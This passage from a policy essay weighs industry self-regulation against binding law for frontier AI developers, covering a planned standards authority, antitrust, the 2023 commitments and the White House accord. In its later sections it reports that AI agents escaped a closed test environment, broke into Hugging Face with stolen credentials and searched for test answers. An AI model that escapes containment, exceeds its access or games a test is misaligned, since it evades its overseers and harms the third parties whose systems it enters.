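- Setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Spelling out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily.
- Accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members thought it might not have the resources to keep up. The group also had not settled who would belong to the authority. They did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though a model that crossed the threshold later might fall under the standards.

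The group was also discussing who might run the authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Well-known outsiders would give the authority credibility, but Christiano's board seat shows how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies they would assess.

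The companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the draft stalled. Stan said it lacked support inside the Trump administration, while 李 attributed the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both explanations may be right, since officials could have been listening to the two executives. The White House then reportedly told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

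If these accounts are accurate, the developers asked for a supervisor and went ahead without one only after they failed to get it. They did not choose to escape supervision, which counts in their favor but does not make the resulting body stronger.

As of 4 December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Unless the authority opens very soon, developers will have to choose their auditors before it can accredit any. A developer that has already signed with an auditor will have some reason to resist standards that the auditor cannot meet.

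### FINRA without the SEC

The reports do not explain how the authority could penalize a developer that broke its rules. Without a law behind it, the authority would have to rely on contracts. Members could agree in advance to pay fines, and a court would probably enforce a reasonable agreement. A fine of several hundred million dollars might then be possible, but only against companies that had agreed to it and had not yet resigned.

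Expulsion would be a much weaker threat than it is at FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. A developer that left the Standards Authority or was expelled from it could go on training and selling models, and would save the cost of complying. It might lose some customers who cared about certification. Banks and hospitals, for instance, could insist on buying from members, but they would need to know what membership guaranteed.

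INPO has managed without fines or a legal duty to join, but it has compulsory insurance and a licensing agency behind it. The authority so far has neither, so INPO's example may not apply to AI developers.

Without an agency in the SEC's role, there would also be nobody to check whether the rules were too weak. If the three founders wanted to let each developer decide which incidents were serious enough to report, an agency that had to approve the rule could refuse, and it would probably invite public comments first. Without that agency, critics could complain but not block the rule. Outsiders also could not easily object to a rule that was too harsh, such as a test that only a very large company could afford.

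The authority could still help developers by providing common tests, a shared definition of an incident and a list of competent auditors, most of which would not require punishing any company. A later law could also adopt the standards and add penalties. But such a body would be more like an ordinary technical standards organization than like FINRA. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was skeptical even of that, 李 reported, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organizations to respond to public worry.

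### When competitors may agree on standards

Rivals that jointly decide how to build and release their products have to worry about antitrust law, even if they only want to make the products safer. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

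Joint technical standards usually fall under the rule of reason, and many are good for competition because they help customers compare products and let small companies make products that work with everyone else's. A standard becomes suspect when companies use it to shut out a rival. In 1980 the largest American maker of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic, so it and its allies packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who would vote to keep plastic out of the electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that this was a form of lobbying exempt from antitrust law.

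Companies that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still violate antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. Companies may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

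This is a problem for the most ambitious safety agreements. If three developers agreed to hold back their next models for six weeks to do more security work, their customers would wait longer for better products, but many of the people who benefited would not be customers. The rule of reason is poorly suited to weighing a business customer's delay against a lower risk of a cyberattack on somebody else. A developer that waits on its own, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem because the law restricts agreements between competitors.

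*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the main dangers for cooperating developers as limiting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. The table roughly shows how these concerns might apply to a standards authority, although a court would look closely at the details.

| Agreement | Likely antitrust risk |
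|---|---|
| Use common tests for dangerous capabilities | Low, if each developer decides what to do with the results |
| Share jailbreaks and incident reports | Low, if developers leave out prices, launch dates and product plans |
| Require every member to meet a minimum standard before release | Moderate, and higher if the standard keeps out competitors without a good technical reason |
| Refuse to do business with developers that do not join | High, because it could be an illegal boycott |
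| Slow down development together | High, because it limits what the members produce |

The lowest-risk agreements are broadly those in the authority's reported plans. The riskiest would give it real power over unwilling developers. NASD's members could legally deny discounts to outsiders because Congress had allowed it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have no such protection if they agreed to deny computing power to AI developers outside the authority.

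Government supervision also helps an industry body defend itself against antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable under antitrust law for ordering its members to cut their direct phone lines to two outside dealers without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions, normally a clear antitrust violation, because the SEC supervised the rates. If the three developers gave up federal oversight, they would lose a possible antitrust defense as well as an enforcer.

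Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. Oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices in the 1930s argued that government officials had known of their scheme and approved of it, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. The White House has reportedly asked AI developers to reach agreement among themselves, but under that ruling the request would probably not protect them if their agreement illegally restricted competition.

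### The cartel charge

Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Fladgate, Ferguson warned that this could look like "moat digging", or building barriers to protect the leading companies.

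Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, was blunter, accusing the dominant American developers in a 13 September blog post of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez, too, has an interest in the matter because he runs a smaller competitor, but he could still be right.

The charge has two parts. The first is that the rules will burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with the authority's standards cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.4 percent of the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. Axios made a similar point about the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that the three leading companies already have.

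Hassabis's main answer is to exempt models below the frontier. The companies' reported plan also leaves out most open-source developers at first, so the founders would bear the early costs. This weakens the accusation that they designed the authority to burden current competitors. A company that hopes to catch up would benefit less, because it would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival.

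The other part of the charge concerns control and is harder to answer. Three companies would choose the benchmarks, define the frontier and accredit the auditors, and later entrants would have to accept their decisions. The three companies might sincerely come to regard their own methods as the safe ones. A developer that used a different technique could then fail a test even if its model was no more dangerous. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, which would help if they had enough votes to block a rule. Reports of the joint project do not describe how its board would vote.

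The dangers remain even if the companies also stand to gain from a standards body. If nobody may coordinate on safety for fear of helping the leaders, the race described by Amodei and others will continue. A weaker reply to the charge that the developers are a cartel is that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have each called for a body that could restrict access to their own companies' models. An established company may welcome strict regulation if it expects to cope better than its competitors.

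### Safe harbors

Antitrust law may discourage more cooperation than it forbids. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination were allowed. That same year, federal agencies withdrew their longstanding joint guidelines on when competitors could work together.

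Felstead suggests both new guidance and new legislation, based on the way the law already treats joint research and information sharing. There are several precedents:

- **Advance review.** A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. This needs no new law, but the answer does not bind private parties that might sue.
- **Reduced damages.** Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, where the usual penalty is three times as much. Courts also have to apply the rule of reason. Congress extended this to standards organizations in 2004, but only those with open and balanced procedures, which an authority run by three companies might not have.
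- **An exemption for particular information.** A 2015 law let companies share details of cyber threats without antitrust liability. A similar law for AI could cover jailbreaks and incident reports.

These would make it safer to share information and write common tests, which developers can mostly do already. None would clearly protect a joint slowdown. To protect one, Congress could exempt only agreements that a public agency had approved. FINRA works roughly this way, and the law also forbids it to adopt rules that burden competition more than necessary. Ferguson could then argue against a particular rule before it took effect, and a company like Cohere could take part without having to join.

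The government could instead authorize several private standards bodies and let developers choose among them. No single group of companies could then control the rules. But developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient body, so the government would still have to supervise all of them.

Some cooperation is going ahead without an antitrust waiver. Fladgate reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. Each would get access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. An agreement between two companies to test products already on sale carries little antitrust risk, but it would not give either access to models the other was still developing.

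## The case that only law can bind AI developers

The planned Standards Authority could fine only developers that had accepted its rules, and a developer could resign if it came to dislike those rules. People who want binding law think every voluntary body has this weakness, because the developer that most needs compelling will stay out or leave. They also expect the developers that stay to weaken their promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

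Customers or insurers might put enough pressure on unwilling developers to make them join the industry body. It is harder to stop members from weakening their promises, because if they all want looser rules, they can vote for them. AI developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, so there is a fair amount of evidence on this problem.

### Critics outside the companies and executives inside them

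Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" on the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing the frontier. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that racing developers make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences. His remedy was legal liability and regulation, together with a change in the race itself, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

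Many critics who want a law do not want AI companies to write it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some AI executives agree that they need a law. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Amodei wrote in his November essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Executives have their own reasons for wanting particular rules, but they also know how much pressure they are under to cut corners. They are more believable when they admit that companies like theirs need outside restraint than when they deny it.

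### The essays of 30 November

Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release.
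3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Capabilities could advance only as fast as safeguards. The government could stop a model that passed a set threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

Under the second principle, the government could also block training and internal use, so it could step in much earlier than under Hassabis's plan. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

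Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and developers that followed the rules could still be sued for harm they caused, according to InfoCom. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would probably have asked for one that blocked both stricter state rules and such lawsuits. OpenAI's plan of June 2026, for example, would have overridden state AI laws. Amodei does not want to stop AI development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

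Altman and Brockman's essay, which appeared a few hours later, is not really a call for law, though people often mention the two together. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan gives governments no specific role. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

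They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A company could therefore dispute whether it had reached a limit, and nobody would have the authority to decide.

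Still, the essay contains a good argument for a law, though it does not propose one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. An agreement among the companies would commit them all to the same standards, but somebody would need to check whether they followed them.

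### What companies did with their 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They agreed, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, publicly report what their models could do, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering much the same ground came into force, so even the signatories treated them as a stopgap.

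Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

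These scores are weaker evidence of broken promises than they look. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero, and companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defenses in detail. Many of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not frontier developers, and presumably cared less about commitments aimed at the most capable models. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping its promise, it gets little credit for doing so and faces little penalty if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should publish evidence of how they meet their commitments that others can verify.

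### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a promise that became too hard to keep. In 2023 the company adopted a responsible scaling policy that sorted models by how dangerous they might be. It pledged not to train or release a model at a given level until it had the safeguards for that level, even if this meant pausing.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models.

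The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that one company alone could not achieve some of the safeguards for the most dangerous models, such as security against the best-funded government hackers. Tests often left it unclear whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it hard to persuade others that a pause was necessary.

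This reasoning is sound but incomplete. In the earlier example of five developers, a developer that takes a precaution alone ends up worse off, and Anthropic had concluded that it was in that position. It was also open about the change, when it could have quietly interpreted the old wording more loosely. But it had made the pledge knowing that rivals might not follow, and it needed no one's permission to withdraw it. Changing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. A statute would also have applied to Anthropic's American rivals, so the company's main reason for abandoning the pledge would have been much weaker.

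### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) noted. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
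2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An external auditor that independently assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

xAI signed the accord, though it is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. This shows that a president can persuade reluctant companies to join. But the accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". If an auditor finds a serious problem, a committee of the developer's own directors, who also answer to shareholders, decides what to do.

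For two months, the companies had no common deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to set up the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would introduce the internal controls, all by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quoted the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date too. None of the deadlines has passed, so it is too early to judge compliance. The White House has not announced a penalty for missing one.

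Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would do. When they signed it, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House has not done so. VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay.

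Voluntary promises may have slightly more legal force than this suggests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. It has punished companies for breaking their own privacy policies, on the theory that they had deceived their customers, and it could try the same with safety promises. But this works best against specific promises, so a company worried about the FTC might make its next promise vaguer.

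### Delays that no law required

The best evidence against the view that only law works is that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

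Anthropic's delay is the more impressive of the two. OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, as almost any company might. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delay was not a response to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. The company had also been listed on the stock market for only two weeks, and investors might have objected. Its shares rose more than 10 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to The Business Times. They were recovering from a fall the week before, and one day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay itself, but it evidently did not alarm them much.

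So developers do sometimes take expensive precautions by themselves, but there are several reasons not to rely on this. Each company decided when to stop, what counted as enough improvement and when to start again. Both acted under intense public attention, shortly before or after elections in which voters had shown they were unhappy about AI, and the prospect of a law may have influenced them. Anthropic was also doing well in the race, and its delay was consistent with its new policy, under which it may still pause if it has a big enough lead. A developer in fourth place would not meet that condition.

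OpenAI's conduct earlier in the year was less reassuring. According to a September New York Times report relayed by Duball, the company had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the report is right, OpenAI became much more careful only after an accident. Nuclear operators did the same after Three Mile Island, but few of the accidents people fear from AI would leave a chance to learn from them.

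### What existing laws require

Some binding rules for frontier developers already exist. The table sets out the main ones.

| Law | Main duties | Penalties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks of a model, secure it, and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
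| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

Illinois will add compulsory audits from 2028. Other governments are at an earlier stage, including Australia's, which made a proposal in November 2026.

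The American fines are too small to deter much. At the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025, the company would earn back a $1 million fine in about 40 minutes. The maximum European fine would be $390 million, which is enough to matter to the company but might still be less than the cost of delaying an important model. The European Commission's other powers are more threatening. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or take it off the European market. No American state can make a developer get approval before it releases a model.

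Laws can also have gaps similar to those in voluntary promises. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, examines two recent incidents involving OpenAI, one at the software library RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. The institute thinks one reason may be that the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. A developer could plausibly argue that a break-in with no lasting damage falls outside this definition.

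The Commission could not yet fine anyone when these incidents happened, so they are not a test of its new powers. They do show that a legal duty depends on its definitions and on somebody noticing when a company has not reported. The Act's main duties also apply to models that a developer puts on the European market. A model that a developer uses only internally in California may fall outside them, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 began in internal tests.

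Existing law may partly constrain AI developers while Congress argues over federal rules. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer crime law. A federal task force, with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as a vice chair, is considering whether existing liability laws can be used to hold AI companies to account, and is due to report around the beginning of February. However, lawsuits come after the harm, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it was unclear which laws applied to harm caused by its chatbots.

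### Slow legislatures and thin expertise

The case for law assumes that legislatures can pass good laws in time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after the original proposal. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wrote in June that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly".

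Congress may move faster in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful and thought Republicans who had seen the consequences of inaction might cooperate. Another difficulty is that House Speaker Mike Johnson has said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House AI task force.

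Supporters of law can answer that a legislature does not have to write the technical standards itself. It can set the goals and let an agency update the details, as the NRC does for reactors. This helps with speed, but the agency still needs the expertise to do the work. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump said when the companies signed the accord. The Institute for Security and Technology found a related problem in OpenAI's plan for a federal law. Many of the obligations it lists, including tests for severe risks and transparency reports that are comparable between companies, depend on other things happening first. Congress could require a test for severe risks next year, but that would not create a reliable test or train people to run it.

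An industry body would face the same scientific problem, though it would have more of the experts. Amodei proposes letting the government license outside testers, so it could use experts it could not hire. Cohen thinks it is important to have AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies", and a law with a budget is probably the most reliable way to pay for it. Industry fees could also pay for it, but the people spending them would depend on the companies they assessed.

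### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would turn regulation to their own advantage. He wrote that risk assessments, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big developer with a single family of models can absorb, but that they would not work at all for the many small custom models businesses are now adopting.

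Sacks is right about fixed costs, and his objection also applies to the Standards Authority. It is weaker against the rules Amodei proposed, because they would apply to frontier developers. California's and New York's laws also spare smaller companies. The difficult cases are in between, such as a business that customizes a powerful open model. Exempting that business would keep its costs down, but VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and modify until few guardrails are left.

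Other critics fear instead that the companies will get a law that is too weak. In October, Anthropic was promoting a draft federal bill to lawmakers. According to a Politico report quoted in Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant called the bill a bad joke.

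The threshold does look high. OpenAI's agents probably would not have met it before they broke into Hugging Face, because nobody seems to have foreseen the attack and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's law uses similar figures, but mainly to decide which risks a developer must plan for, and a high bar makes more sense for planning than for stopping a dangerous model. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei wrote more broadly that the government should be able to block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public".

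Sacks and Merchant could both be right. A law might burden small companies with a lot of paperwork and still almost never stop a large one from doing what it wants. This is a real danger whenever the regulated companies supply much of the expertise and write the first draft. But it is a poor reason to prefer an industry body, because there the companies also write the final draft. A legislature at least hears from the companies' critics and competitors in public, and voters can remove its members.

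### Developers abroad

American law cannot directly bind a developer in China. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei replies that the United States should slow its rivals as well as itself. He would block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centers, and do more to protect model weights and trade secrets. He supports three bills, which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In late November, lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defense bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

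If export controls work, American developers could be more careful without losing their lead. But the controls do not make Chinese developers more careful, and might encourage them to cut corners to catch up. A government can refuse access to its market, as the EU can under the AI Act, but a developer that does not need American customers could ignore an American ban. An industry body founded by three American companies would have even less influence over Chinese developers, so this is an argument for international agreements more than for self-regulation.

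### INPO had a regulator beside it

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that these worries about promises are speculative, while INPO has worked for more than four decades. But INPO has always worked alongside the NRC, which licensed and inspected the same plants and closed Peach Bottom after INPO's warnings had failed. INPO's threat of suspension also depends on federal insurance rules.

A licensing regulator is not enough either. The NRC was supervising Three Mile Island when the accident happened, and the industry created INPO because government regulation had not prevented the accident. Nuclear operators added an industry body to a system in which the government could already shut them down. The companies planning the Standards Authority would start with the industry body, and no American agency can yet shut them down.

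## Would AI developers enforce rules against one another?

As long as no agency can shut a frontier developer down, an industry body's punishments have to come from the offender's competitors. Nuclear operators have gone some way towards punishing one another. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown. But the operators who founded INPO gained little from one another's weaknesses, while AI developers compete for the same customers, engineers and investors.

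### What competition does to sharing and punishment

Many American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and INPO continued to operate, so an industry body can evidently survive some rivalry among its members. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, so a plant's owner loses almost no competitive advantage by telling other operators how it stopped a valve from sticking.

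AI developers will be more willing to share attackers' methods than their own mistakes, because describing a mistake may reveal valuable information to competitors. One of the models in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased research system, and Anthropic and Google would have learned something about what OpenAI was building from a full account of how it escaped. The Frontier Model Forum's members have promised not to use shared information to improve their products, but an engineer who learns that a method works cannot easily forget it.

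AI developers have been slow to commit even to reporting mistakes. In September, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He wanted one, and OpenAI was working on it. In the same article, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. A company might oppose a particular state's bill for good reasons, but it is hard to picture the same company voting for tough audits of itself in an industry body.

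Competition could make punishing a developer profitable for its rivals. Suppose an industry body suspended OpenAI's sales for six weeks, which would cost the company about $1.5 billion at its projected 2025 revenue. If four rivals split half of that equally, each would gain almost $190 million. In the earlier example of five developers, by contrast, the other four had to pay to punish the fifth.

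Rival developers might be too willing to punish one another, which would give the accused reason to distrust even a fair verdict. Makers of steel conduit, for example, used a safety code against a competitor. Or developers might tacitly agree to go easy on one another, as Nasdaq's dealers did for years.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Developers are more likely to enforce rules against one another if an accident at one of them harms them all. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. The best test of this in AI so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data.

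OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they searched for the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. Axios reported that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

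Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* in International Business Times UK. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind. The attack was therefore alarming mainly because nobody had told the agents to do it. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was isolating its test environments better and monitoring them more closely.

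### Who bore the consequences

Hugging Face suffered the direct harm, and it would presumably have had no vote in a body run by frontier developers. OpenAI has faced most of the legal consequences. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (MLex, 2026, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*). In late September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

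California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, after telling investigators there had been more than 80. It also alleges that during the September escape, which came after OpenAI had tightened its security, the company detected the problem within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. No court has tested these claims.

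California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could instead count each person misled as a violation, which might make the total far larger. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably worry the company more than the penalties.

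OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A company in trouble naturally prefers to describe its failure as the whole industry's. Its rivals would normally stress how they differ from it. Amodei therefore deserves credit for telling other developers to treat the incident as their own.

Consequences for the rivals are harder to find. The clearest case of one developer's problems affecting another began before the attack and did not involve an accident. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and Axios reported that this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic later had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6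 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and restrict access, according to Nolan. Regulators who see the same danger in several companies' products may well restrict them all.

After the attack on Hugging Face, six companies signed the White House accord, which will require some sacrifice from each of them. However, new models were also causing alarm that summer, so the attack cannot fully explain the accord. Three Mile Island halted the development of nuclear power in the United States, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

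Customers' behavior would be better evidence. If an accident at one developer damages all of them, businesses should respond by buying less AI from every developer. If it damages only that developer, its customers should move to rivals, who would then have a reason to welcome its accidents. The companies' total revenue cannot settle this, because demand for AI has been growing so quickly that the growth would hide large losses. A survey of customers who changed supplier would help.

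Share prices could also help show whether investors expect one AI developer's accident to harm the others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one American chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis had hit the industry. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, so they can't show how investors reacted to the July attack, but they could show how investors react to the next accident. If the shares fell after another developer's accident, that would suggest investors expect the damage to be shared, while a rise would suggest they expect Anthropic to win customers.

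The Hugging Face attack did too little lasting harm to show what a catastrophe would do. It suggests that after smaller accidents, other developers share some of the political consequences, but the offender faces most of the legal ones. This gives developers a reason to want common rules, but a weaker reason to spend money and lose goodwill enforcing them.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a far worse accident and responded much as nuclear operators had. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and people who did not live near a plant generally did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989, the industry's American trade association started a program called Responsible Care.

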